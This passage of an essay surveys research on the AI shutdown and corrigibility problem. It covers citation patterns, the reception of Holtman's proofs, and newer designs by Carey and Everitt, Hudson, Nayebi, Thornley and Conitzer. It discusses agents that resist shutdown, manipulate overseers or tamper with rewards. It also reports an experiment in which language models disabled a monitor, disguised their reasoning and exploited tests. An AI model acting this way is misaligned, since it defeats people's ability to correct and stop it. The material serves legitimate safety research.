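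| Turner and Tadepalli, retargetable decisions | NeurIPS, 2022 | 2 |

Neither of the single-author papers is among the six. The causal-diagram work had an organised group behind it. According to FHI, the Oxford institute where Armstrong worked, Carey and Everitt founded the Causal Incentives Working Group in late 2020, and it soon had four papers in major conferences and journals. The group's publication list also marks two early preprints as superseded by the 2021 paper, so a newcomer knows which one to read.

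By April 2026, the off-switch paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had 183 citations, according to the online reference site Longterm Wiki. That figure is rough, since the entry's summary credits the paper to the wrong person. In the same month, the academic database Scopus counted 50 citations for the reward-tampering paper. Scopus misses many preprints, so its counts run lower than Google Scholar's.

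*AI safety*, a profile by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University with data up to December 2024, covers about 31,270 articles from 2017 to 2022. These articles, selected using a broad definition of AI safety, average 45 citations each, compared with 21 for AI articles generally. The reward-tampering paper is therefore about typical for safety research, and the off-switch paper has roughly four times the average, though the counts come from different databases and dates.

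The most cited alignment papers have far more citations than the work on shutdown incentives. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) selected four with more than 1,000 Google Scholar citations each: *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), and two 2022 papers on training language models with human feedback. They were chosen partly for their high counts, so they show how much attention an alignment paper could get rather than what a good one could expect. Still, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* came out in the same year as the conference version of the off-switch game and has at least five times as many citations.

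These totals do not show when the papers drew interest. Riedel and Deibel, who released a bibliography of research on transformative AI safety in 2020, had citation counts for nearly every paper but not the dates of those citations. They also warned that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper, which is a poor guide to its importance.

### What the surveys could see

The 2018 literature review by Everitt, Lea and Hutter included shutdown among the field's problems. It came out before Holtman's proofs, the power-seeking theorems and most of the causal-diagram work.

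Riedel and Deibel's bibliography covered 2016 to 2020, and their method favoured authors at safety-focused organisations. They aimed for near-complete coverage of formal papers from 17 such organisations, including DeepMind, MIRI and the Berkeley group's centre, and asked each for a list of its work. A yearly review for donors on the Effective Altruism Forum also assessed research by organisation. Both could easily miss a researcher with no institution. When a commenter on the post announcing the bibliography, *TAI safety bibliographic database*, complained of a tilt towards large organisations, the compilers replied that the tilt was towards safety organisations of any size. They had no easy way to track unaffiliated researchers, and conceded that "it's not fair".

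Their figures also show how small the field was. They counted 92 technical safety papers from all organisations in 2019 and 82 in 2020, on every topic from decision theory to robustness. The number from safety organisations fell from 73 to 50, and they could not explain the drop. Blog posts and other web items in the database rose from 125 to 161, but they collected these haphazardly.

*Researching Alignment Research* (2022), by Kirchner and colleagues, mapped the literature with automated methods and found it growing quickly, with several subfields emerging in parallel. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum, a moderated site linked to LessWrong, and applied work mostly as preprints. *Unintentional AI safety research* reports that about half of the researchers in another 2022 survey regarded the Alignment Forum as their main place to share research. People could read and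 argue about a result there and leave hardly any trace in Google Scholar, so low citation counts probably understate how many people read the theory. Holtman's proofs, however, drew little attention on the forums either.

### The reception of Holtman's proofs

Holtman announced *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* on LessWrong in 2019, along with the code for his simulations. A few specialists engaged with the work. In his 2020 conference paper, he thanks Armstrong, Carey, Everitt and David Krueger for feedback on drafts.

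In 2021 Holtman published a survey of the different meanings of corrigibility on the Alignment Forum. In it he said that later designs provably meet more of the 2015 conditions, and linked to his own paper. Yudkowsky, one of the four people who wrote those conditions, replied that he had never seen the paper. Before looking at it, he said he "would be very surprised if it fulfilled the claims made in the abstract", and told readers not to take such large claims at face value.

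Turner agreed with him. He had about half an hour, read some six of the 35 pages and spent the rest of the time writing a reply. The abstract promises a safety layer that adds corrigibility to "arbitrarily advanced utility maximizing agents", including future AGI. If that were true, Turner argued, he could hand over AIXI with any utility function and get back a useful agent that never resisted deactivation, which would be an absolute breakthrough. His more specific objections were these:

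- Nobody knows how to make an agent's model of the world reliably pick out the right event. A signal from the button does not tell AIXI whether a person pressed it or a rock fell on it.
- Indifference to the button may be necessary for corrigible behaviour, but he did not believe it was sufficient.
- The paper calls an agent corrigible when it satisfies a formal property that might correspond to corrigible behaviour in certain situations. Turner wrote POWER in capitals to avoid exactly this confusion.

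Holtman was puzzled that anyone found the claims large. The abstract limits them to "a large set of non-hostile universes", and much of the paper covers where the proof stops applying. He used "corrigible" as shorthand for six listed properties, which is normal in mathematics, and had assumed that readers would connect the word with the 2015 list. His answer about the button was that engineers routinely get systems to recognise a simple stop signal. He advised against building an agent that might rebuild its whole way of reasoning. He suspected his critics wanted a proof of perfect safety under all circumstances, and said he could offer only a lower risk.

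Turner then said he was judging the abstract, not the paper's contributions. He still thought the abstract's wording read as a claim about how real systems would behave after deployment, which was a fair complaint. Neither critic identified an error in the proof, but neither had set out to look for one.

By late 2022 an essay contest on corrigibility was under way. Holtman welcomed it "because almost nobody is working on it", but doubted that 500-word entries judged first by students would achieve much. He thought the technical problem was mostly solved, and that the policy problem of forcing companies to use the solutions was still open. When readers asked which papers he meant, he listed about ten with comments, and advised against reading his 2019 paper first, "or maybe even at all". One reader, who had by then read less than half of that paper, thought it solved a toy problem, but that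 it would still be a big deal if it solved the version that had defeated MIRI.

In 2023 people began calling the proof "Holtman's neglected result". One LessWrong user found it exciting but asked for a summary because the paper was 35 pages long. Another spent an hour or two on the paper and reported that the proof failed, which was partly mistaken. Holtman wrote that he could not fully blame the world for neglecting a paper so mathematically dense. He was more upset about the neglect of his two later papers, which present the same results more accessibly.

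### How "corrigibility" changed its meaning

The term dates from May 2014, when Yudkowsky asked on Facebook for help naming the idea and Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, suggested "corrigible reasoning". By 2021 Yudkowsky thought he had coined it himself, until a commenter found the old thread.

Soares and colleagues gave two definitions of corrigibility in 2015, a broad description and a set of five conditions about a shutdown button. In 2017 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, used the word "in the broadest possible sense", mainly for an agent that actively helps people stay in control. Turner proposed in 2020 that a corrigible AI lets people modify its policy and does not manipulate them. Holtman's survey shows how much these definitions can differ. An agent might ask questions that help people work out what they want while resisting every change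 to its own goal. An agent that never resists the button will also let someone press it by accident, so even perfect corrigibility in this sense would not make it perfectly safe.

Holtman gave up trying to define "corrigibility" and avoided the word in his later papers as far as he could. Others wrote narrower definitions. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* defines a variant called shutdown instructability. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* divides corrigibility into deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and a limited task reward. It presents the "first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game", six years after Holtman's proof. This claim does not conflict with Holtman's, because the two concern different lists of conditions in different models.

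*Corrigibility Transformation* (ICML 2026) calls a goal corrigible if it allows changes requested through designated channels, and states that earlier work specified no goals that were both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. Holtman could reasonably object that his agent performs as well as a normal one until its shutdown button is pressed, though whether he would be right depends on the definition of corrigibility.

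### Testing the explanations

Holtman's short explanation was that people do not read mathematics, but by his own account easier versions of the same results did no better. Difficulty did not keep people away from Turner's theorems either. The host of the Technical AI Safety Podcast called Turner's paper tricky, then went through it with him in detail in *TASP Ep 3 Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Turner had also explained the work in a LessWrong post, which the site included in its review of the best posts of 2019. Holtman wrote an explanatory series too, on counterfactual planning, so a good explanation was not enough by itself to draw attention.

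The groups also used different formalisms, so one would expect few comparisons between them, and few readers for those comparisons. *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020) compared Armstrong's definitions with those of Everitt and Hutter and drew a single comment, from Carey. Carey suggested a translation in which a learning process is uninfluenceable if the agent's decision never changes the reward function in any individual case, and unriggable if the changes cancel out on average. The comment got no reply. The groups did read each other's drafts, though, so the different formalisms probably did more to slow them in building on one another's results than to reduce their readership. If so, each group should have cited mainly itself, which a map of who cited whom would test.

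In 2021, Yudkowsky and Turner reacted warily to the abstract of Holtman's paper because it claimed more than the paper proved. The paper had already been out for more than a year, so their distrust cannot explain the earlier silence. Broad claims may even attract readers. Turner's dissertation moves from a theorem about most reward functions to a prediction about real agents, and his work drew more debate than any other in this literature. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a profile of Hadfield-Menell, credits the off-switch paper with proving that an AI told to maximise its chance of completing a task would tend to disable its switch over time, although the game in that paper has only a single decision about the switch.

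If confusion over "corrigibility" made this work less noticed, papers with the word in their titles should have drawn less attention. None of the six papers that reached the large conferences has it in the title, and the two in the table that do were a workshop paper and a preprint. However, the 2015 paper remained the standard reference, and Holtman's later papers dropped the word without gaining many readers. The drift does seem to have hidden some work. Holtman remarked that "Safely Interruptible Agents" plays down its connection to corrigibility, so someone searching for the term could easily miss it.

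The small, fully known worlds studied in this research can seem remote from large neural networks. Turner told Holtman that AGI built with present methods would be "way messier than AIXI", and Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge the gap in their abstract. Riedel and Deibel found that papers closer to near-term subjects, such as autonomous vehicles, have wider audiences and can dominate citation counts. Yet the 2021 power-seeking theorems also concern small, fully known worlds, and they appeared at NeurIPS. A fairer check of whether this gap reduces attention would compare papers on the same subject from the same year, such as two from 2017 on interruptibility, one that tests it on neural networks and one that proves it for agents with tables.

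Language models cannot explain the early neglect of shutdown research, because three of the four heavily cited alignment papers date from 2021 or 2022, after Holtman's proof had already gone unnoticed. They could have widened the citation gap after that. If they did, yearly counts should show that the 2017 paper on human preferences received most of its citations after 2021, while citations of the shutdown papers levelled off.

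Holtman put more weight on a belief that the problem was hopeless. In his view, the 2015 paper started a myth that corrigibility is extremely hard, which people repeated without having read MIRI's technical papers. The 2022 discussion supports him on one point, because a reader asked him what was wrong with MIRI's impossibility results when MIRI had only proved that one approach fails. He named two habits that sustain the belief. Many models define an AGI as having an infinite time horizon, which makes a short-sighted AGI logically impossible within them. Critics can also always invent an environment that breaks a given design, and then conclude that the real problem remains unsolved. But some of these counterexamples are good, such as johnswentworth's machine that ignores the button. The belief may also have attracted people to the problem, since the organisers of the 2022 contest evidently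 thought that prizes might produce progress.

The small number of researchers explains more than any of these. An idea pursued by only one or two people should stall when they leave, and it should last longer where a group can replace them. Holtman moved into European policy and joined the committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act, and by 2023 he had no time to follow the forums. The causal-incentives group, with members at DeepMind and two universities, kept publishing. Such departures mattered more because the field was small. In 2019, when Riedel and Deibel counted 92 technical safety papers, 15,920 people submitted work to NeurIPS alone, according to *Unintentional AI safety research*. The surveys also looked for work at organisations, while Holtman was working alone in Eindhoven.

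## What shutdown research since 2023 took from this work

The causal-incentives group produced the most direct continuation of the earlier work. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt restated the shutdown problem in the causal notation of 2021 and used it to compare three of the older designs.

### The shutdown problem as a diagram

Their example is a chatbot trained to keep a person talking for as long as possible. She may or may not value the conversation. The chatbot can steer her away from ending it, or open a new chat window after she has ended it. The causal diagram contains this chain, and other arrows may connect the same variables:

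$$D_1 \to H \to D_2 \to S \to U$$

D₁ is what the agent does before any instruction, and H is the person's instruction, with H = 0 meaning "shut down". D₂ is how the agent responds, and S = 0 means the agent and all its sub-agents have shut down. U is how good the result is for the person. Because D₂ and S are separate, the model can represent an agent that complies but has already built machines that keep running, or a person who shuts the agent down whatever it decides. The 2015 model had no variable for the person's interests.

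Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown instructable if three conditions hold:

- *Obedience.* If someone sets the instruction to "shut down", the agent shuts down with certainty: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The do() extends this to situations in which the person would not normally give the instruction.
- *Vigilance.* The person asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the agent continue would be worse for her than stopping it. She may also ask more often than that.
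- *Caution.* Shutting the agent down has an expected utility of at least 0 for her, where 0 is a neutral outcome.

Without the caution condition, an agent could be obedient and have a vigilant overseer, yet make itself so indispensable, for instance by taking over the power grid, that the overseer never dared to stop it.

An agent that meets all three conditions has non-negative expected benefit for the person. To see why, let **pa** be what she knows when she decides. If continuing would be worse than stopping, she asks and the agent stops, so the result is the same as stopping. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Averaging over everything she might know gives

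$$\mathbb{E}[U] = \sum_{\mathbf{pa}} P(\mathbf{pa})\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}] \;\ge\; \sum_{\mathbf{pa}} P(\mathbf{pa})\,\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid \mathbf{pa}] = \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$$

where $U_{S=0}$ is the utility she would get if the agent shut down. If the conversation is worth +1 to her half the time and −1 otherwise, a chatbot that leaves her judgement alone and obeys is worth 0.5.

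The proof relies mainly on vigilance, which depends on the person as much as on the agent. The 2015 conditions concern incentives, but this definition concerns only behaviour, so it applies even to agents that don't maximise anything. It still permits some manipulation. For example, an agent could manipulate people into giving it more computing power while curing cancer, provided that the total effect was good.

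The paper also settled a conjecture from the forums. In 2020 Turner suggested that people want corrigible agents because such agents do not obstruct them, meaning that people would do at least as well with the agent as without it even if they changed their minds. Michael Dennis replied that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve this. *Human Control* proves that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive under every change of values and behaviour that keeps the person vigilant. Stopping at the right times is not enough to make an agent non-obstructive. One chatbot in the paper manipulates the person into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite of what she says. It stops whenever she would have wanted it to, but if she comes to care only about being obeyed, its value to her is −1.

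### How the older designs fail

Carey and Everitt then tested three designs against the definition, and each can fail:

- *Utility indifference* makes the agent obey only in situations that actually arise under its policy, and only if nothing it did earlier has made obedience impossible. The agent can therefore still build the unstoppable machinery of 2015.
- *Causal indifference*, Taylor's proposal, avoids that failure because the agent also plans for a world in which the instruction to stop has come. But suppose its normal reward includes a small bonus for an action that happens to manipulate the person. The agent ignores the effect on her instruction and takes the bonus. She then sometimes fails to stop it when she wants to, and her expected utility in their example is −1/4.
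- *Value learning*, the Berkeley approach, depends on the robot's model of the person. In their example she has one of three preferences, and the robot expects that manipulating her will shift her report by one place. It therefore manipulates her and corrects for the shift, which it expects to be worth more than 2/3 to her. If manipulation doesn't affect this particular person, the correction is wrong and the result is −2/3. A robot that simply left her alone and followed her report would have given her 2/3 either way.

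"Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms" (Carey and Everitt, 2023) concludes that no earlier algorithm was fully shutdown instructable, and offers one that is. The new algorithm maximises any reward function subject to obedience, vigilance and caution as hard constraints, so it is shutdown instructable by definition. But vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility function, and a designer who had that function could simply maximise it. Carey had raised much the same objection to the off-switch theorems in 2017. As partial substitutes, the paper suggests attainable utility preservation for caution, and indifference methods to remove the incentive to lie.

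### Rewards predicted as if updates could be refused

Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto, who did much of the work while visiting the Berkeley group's centre, took another approach in *Corrigibility Transformation*. If an agent can refuse an update to its goal at no cost, it has no reason to spend anything on other ways of preventing the update. Its resistance then comes down to one yes-or-no choice, which designers can reward directly. Shutdown counts as one kind of update. The construction has four steps:

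1. Give the agent, with every action, a free choice between accepting and refusing any update that arrives.
2. Estimate how much the agent would earn in the long run, under its original goal G, if it took action a and refused updates. Call this $Q_G(s, a_0)$.
3. Reward the agent with this estimate whether it accepts or refuses, and add a small bonus δ for accepting.
4. Set the discount factor to 0, so that only this immediate reward counts, and give the reward when the agent chooses the action, before the action has any effect.

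In symbols, with i = 1 for accepting and i = 0 for refusing:

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta\cdot\mathbb{1}[i = 1]$$

The off-switch grid of 2017, on which Hudson based one experiment, shows the effect. The table uses the average reward of each route, treats each route as one action and sets δ = 1:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Short route, refuse shutdown | 42 | 42 |
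| Short route, accept shutdown | −29 | 43 |
| Detour to the button, refuse | 38 | 38 |
| Detour to the button, accept | 38 | 39 |

With the original goal, the agent takes the short route and refuses to shut down. If it couldn't refuse, it would make the detour. With the transformed goal, it takes the short route and accepts shutdown.

Hudson's reward, unlike the payment in utility indifference, contains no estimate of what happens after a shutdown, so the agent gains nothing by sabotaging it. The agent also strictly prefers accepting shutdown, rather than being indifferent.

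Holtman's counterfactual planner acts as if its present goal will stay in force, and Hudson's agent in effect does the same. But Holtman's planner needs its designers to build an altered model of the world for it to plan in, whereas Hudson's agent can learn its estimates from experience because it really can refuse a change of goal.

The guarantees are similar too. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if protecting it from updates sent through designated channels would never change which actions are best. Hudson's main theorem is that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until the first request for an update, the agent performs as well as it would with the original goal. Hudson assumes that the original goal places no value on the agent having that goal, and that an action has the same results whatever goal the agent has. Holtman's 2019 proof relied on nearly the same two assumptions. Hudson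 adds that no other corrigible goal performs better, and that the agent also accepts overrides mid-action.

Some gaps in the earlier work remain. An agent that can disable the update channel at no cost has no reason not to, so Hudson advises designers to make interference at least slightly costly. If dismantling the button yields useful parts, the estimate rises and the agent dismantles it, as in Holtman's factory. The agent also has no reason to maintain equipment it needs only for shutting down.

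Hudson handles sub-agents by letting the agent refuse updates on their behalf and penalising every action that creates a sub-agent without a corrigible goal. The proof assumes that designers know which actions those are. If their list left out creating the disobedient machine that johnswentworth described, the penalty would not apply to that action.

Hudson tested the idea on two grids, and the transformed goal did better on both than ordinary training, extra rewards for updates or forced acceptance, though large rewards came close on one grid. In a third experiment, Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to. When told in the prompt that they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead,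 they did so 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still exploited the tests about 92% of the time, because the transformation does not improve the original goal. Hudson did not train the models on the transformed goal, so the experiment shows only that models can follow such a goal when a prompt describes it.

### Ranked objectives and the limits of checking

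*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University, starts from the result that no single reward function makes an agent that maximises its discounted total reward meet all five 2015 conditions in every environment with three features. In these environments, a shutdown action leads to a permanent state with a reward of 0, a tampering action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine one, and some outcomes that people consider catastrophic have a slightly positive reward.

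With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1 without tampering, an agent that doesn't tamper can earn at most 10. Tampering that sets every later reward to 2.1 is worth 0.9 × 21 = 18.9, so the agent tampers. This half of the argument applies to agents that maximise whatever reward they receive. The redesigned agents in Everitt and Hutter's work on reward tampering judge their plans by their current reward function, so they would gain nothing by tampering, but they could still have a reason to avoid the shutdown action.

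Nayebi's alternative is a set of five objectives in strict order of priority:

1. Wait for the person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working as well as it would if the agent did nothing.
3. Say only true things.
4. Have little impact, measured by an extension of attainable utility preservation to agents that see only part of the world.
5. Do the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum, with the weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a safety objective. If task utility lies between −10 and 10 and any side effect scores −0.1 or lower on the fourth objective, weights of 340, 230, 220, 210 and 1 satisfy the theorem. Acting without approval then loses 2 × 340 = 680. The agent could gain at most 440 + 210 + 20 = 670 on truthfulness, impact and the task together, so it waits.

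This agent still maximises a single number at each step, which the impossibility result seems to rule out. Its protection depends on what the first four terms reward and on the assumption that nobody can change them.

In a single round, Nayebi's agent provably asks before every action, even if the person makes mistakes. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion game, always asking scores 1 and the optimal policy scores 1.75. Nayebi's agent can also send messages. If it truthfully reports which kind of code it has, the person can approve exactly the right cases, and always asking scores 2. Nayebi's model does not count the person's time, although work on the off-switch game had already shown that the burden of asking matters.

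Nayebi relies directly on a theorem by Carey and Everitt to show that the person's expected benefit is not negative if the person is vigilant and shutdown is harmless. The theorem applies because an agent that always waits is obedient.

The guarantee over many rounds is much weaker than the one for a single round. It requires every safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weighted objectives' largest values. The margin for low impact cannot exceed that objective's weight, which is less than a quarter of the sum, so γ must be below 1/9. Such an agent values a reward two steps away at most at about 1% of its size. The bound on the probability of failure also multiplies the agent's errors by a factor that grows with every round. At γ = 0.1, this factor is 11,111 after five rounds. The guarantee of benefit over many rounds requires every safe step to yield the highest possible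 task utility.

Nayebi also proved that no method can always tell whether an agent will ever misbehave. For any computer program, one can build an agent that misbehaves if and only if the program eventually stops, so such a method could tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. This rules out a universal test for agents that an attacker may have altered, but it does not stop designers from proving things about a particular agent they built. Nayebi showed that, for a fixed number of steps, a randomised check can run in reasonable time and reveal only whether the agent is safe.

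The longer version, also titled *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, calls the framework implementable and suggests a way to measure each objective in a language model. The version published in February 2026 says the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley approached the problem through preferences instead of rewards. His 2024 paper requires an agent to shut down when someone presses a button, to neither prevent nor cause the press, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. These are the 2015 conditions, except the one about sub-agents.

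*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by Thorstad, sets out his first theorem. The theorem assumes an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. The agent's preferences are transitive and do not depend on which other options are available, and it prefers higher chances of better outcomes. It plans by predicting its own later choices and does not care about interfering with the button for its own sake. If such an agent prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, it will reliably prevent the press, and if it prefers the reverse, it will cause one.

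Thornley's result resembles the 2015 theorems about shutdown bonuses that are too low or too high, but it is more general because it does not assume two utility functions combined in a particular way. Its premises involve no causal diagram, compensating utility term or average over reward functions, so it comes from the 2015 problem rather than the mathematics of 2018 to 2022.

Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences, so that it prefers one possible future to another only if both last equally long. This differs from indifference. An indifferent agent will choose an option that gives it 0.1 more, which is how the 2015 agent came to build its unstoppable machinery. Thornley's agent has no preference between a short future and a long one, and it still has none if the long one improves slightly.

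Thornley and his colleagues train agents on small grids in the style of *AI Safety Gridworlds*. An agent scores well if it chooses randomly among the possible lengths of a run and collects as many coins as it can for each length. Thorstad objects that this sacrifices performance. Even if the best short run collects 1 coin and the best long run 100, the agent picks the short run half the time and averages 50.5. Hudson objects that the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were certain.

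Thorstad also questions whether the theorem describes the situation that matters, in which people have already asked the agent to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would be bad, so the agent might now prefer to shut down. He acknowledges that this is the Berkeley argument of 2016. Carey's objection about faulty models therefore also applies.

### Giving the agent shutdown as a goal

A third group of philosophers and computer scientists suggested that if most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, designers could make shutdown the goal. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed this in *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025), and Conitzer worked out a possible setup in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026). Conitzer credits both their paper and Martin, Everitt and Hutter's 2016 work on death in AIXI, which used negative rewards as a tripwire. Conitzer's argument draws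 on the tripwire idea but does not use the 2016 theorems.

The agent's main goal is to shut itself down, and its second goal is to be useful. It runs inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments). The outer one is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak and has an easy shutdown button just outside it. Any ability that would worry the designers should be enough to escape the inner sandbox. For example, visiting a certain public web page could open it, so an agent that gained unrestricted access to the internet could shut itself down at once. An agent too weak to escape would do better to work on its task.

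Conitzer gives an informal proof that people would never create a dangerous AI under this scheme. The proof assumes that for every dangerous level of ability, a lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox. It also assumes that developers test an AI somewhere between the two levels before building a stronger one, that this AI presses the button immediately, and that developers then stop. The conclusion follows easily, so the argument depends on whether these assumptions hold. Rather than stop, developers might strengthen the inner sandbox each time the agent escaped, until it was too strong to serve as a warning. An agent might also take drastic steps to make its shutdown more certain, such as creating other AIs to check that the shutdown had worked.

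The scheme deliberately breaks the 2015 condition against causing one's own shutdown, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* also drops.

### What the reference lists show

The table separates the earlier work that each of the five later papers builds on from the work it only cites.

| Later paper | Builds on | Cites without building on |
|---|---|---|
| *Human Control* | The 2015 definition, causal diagrams, indifference, the off-switch game | Holtman's 2019 proof, safe interruptibility, the power-seeking theorems |
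| *Corrigibility Transformation* | The 2015 conditions, the 2017 off-switch grid | Holtman's 2020 paper, safe interruptibility, the off-switch game, pessimistic agents |
| *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* | The 2015 conditions, Garber and colleagues' game, attainable utility preservation, *Human Control* | Safe interruptibility, reward tampering |
| Conitzer | The 2016 tripwire | The 2015 paper, the off-switch game, *Human Control*, the power-seeking theorems |
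| *Revisiting the shutdown problem* | The 2015 problem, the off-switch game | Safe interruptibility, the power-seeking theorems |

All five papers cite the 2015 paper and the off-switch game. Four cite attainable utility preservation, which Nayebi built into a design. Three cite the power-seeking theorems, either as a reason to worry or to criticize them, but none of the new designs uses them. Causal diagrams reached the later work mainly through Carey and Everitt themselves. Nayebi uses their theorem on benefit, but its proof barely relies on the diagram.

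Other ideas reappeared in work that did not build on the earlier research. Nayebi's second objective, to keep the off switch working, covers part of the sixth condition that Holtman added in 2019, but Nayebi does not cite Holtman. Hudson cites Holtman's design only to set it aside, arguing that it requires a world model that leaves out the agent itself. That is not quite fair to the 2019 paper, which put the agent's reward function inside the simulated world. Hudson's agents nevertheless ignore future updates in much the same way as Holtman's.

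None of the new designs uses the compensating term that Armstrong, Soares and Holtman worked on for most of a decade, Armstrong and Leike's conditions on learning a reward function, or the modified-action processes of Langlois and Everitt. Four of the five papers cite safe interruptibility, but none uses its learning theory. Hudson keeps the word "interruptible" but redefines it to mean that the possibility of an override never changes which action is best.

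Ignorance can't explain all of these gaps. Hudson knew Holtman's work well enough to criticise it and gave feedback on both Nayebi's paper and Conitzer's, but neither paper cites Holtman.
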